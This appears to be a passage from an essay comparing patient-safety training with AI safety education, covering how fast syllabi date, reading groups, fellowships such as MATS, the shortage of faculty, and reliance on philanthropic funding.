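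AI safety material also dates much faster. The Model for Improvement has stayed at the centre of the Open School's teaching through IHI's course revisions. In October 2024 Jones was considering dropping BlueDot's material on AI control, which covers safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Participants had seen it as less relevant than that week's other topics. By summer 2026 MATS had a research stream on control, and Georgia Tech's organisers had taken members to a conference on it. A department that spent two years approving a fixed syllabus might have left out a topic its students would soon need. Harvard has partly avoided this problem with a "topics" course, which the teacher can change each year.

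Informal teaching is more useful in AI safety than in medicine because practical work is easier to arrange. Open School students needed access to a hospital to practise improving care, whereas AI safety students can run experiments on a model with a computer, some money for compute and a mentor. MATS and SPAR can provide all three without a university's help.

### Lessons that carry over

Regular meetings seem to help people finish programs in both patient safety and AI safety, whether or not the field has accreditors or an agreed definition of harm. But they also make programs more expensive to expand, because every group of eight needs a leader.

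AI safety fellowships also face the shortage of trained faculty that clerkship directors complained of. Georgia Tech's organisers say this is why they struggle to find research projects for people who finish their reading groups. They tried to mentor six projects themselves and expect only two to produce anything publishable. Fellowships could help by training lecturers as well as students, as East Carolina University's faculty fellowship did.

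Voluntary programs in both fields also miss people who aren't interested. This is hardly a problem for MATS, since a reluctant researcher would be of little use, but it is a serious one if every AI developer should know how to test a system for dangerous behaviour. More reading groups won't reach the uninterested, and without an accreditor, the most direct remedy is for departments to put the material into courses their students already have to take.

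Free access can end in AI safety too, as it did at the Open School. BlueDot and Kairos depend heavily on philanthropy, and both have received large grants from the same funder. If that funder changed its priorities, many of the free courses and student groups could shrink at once. Universities that had relied on them to teach the subject would then have to find their own teachers quickly or stop offering it.
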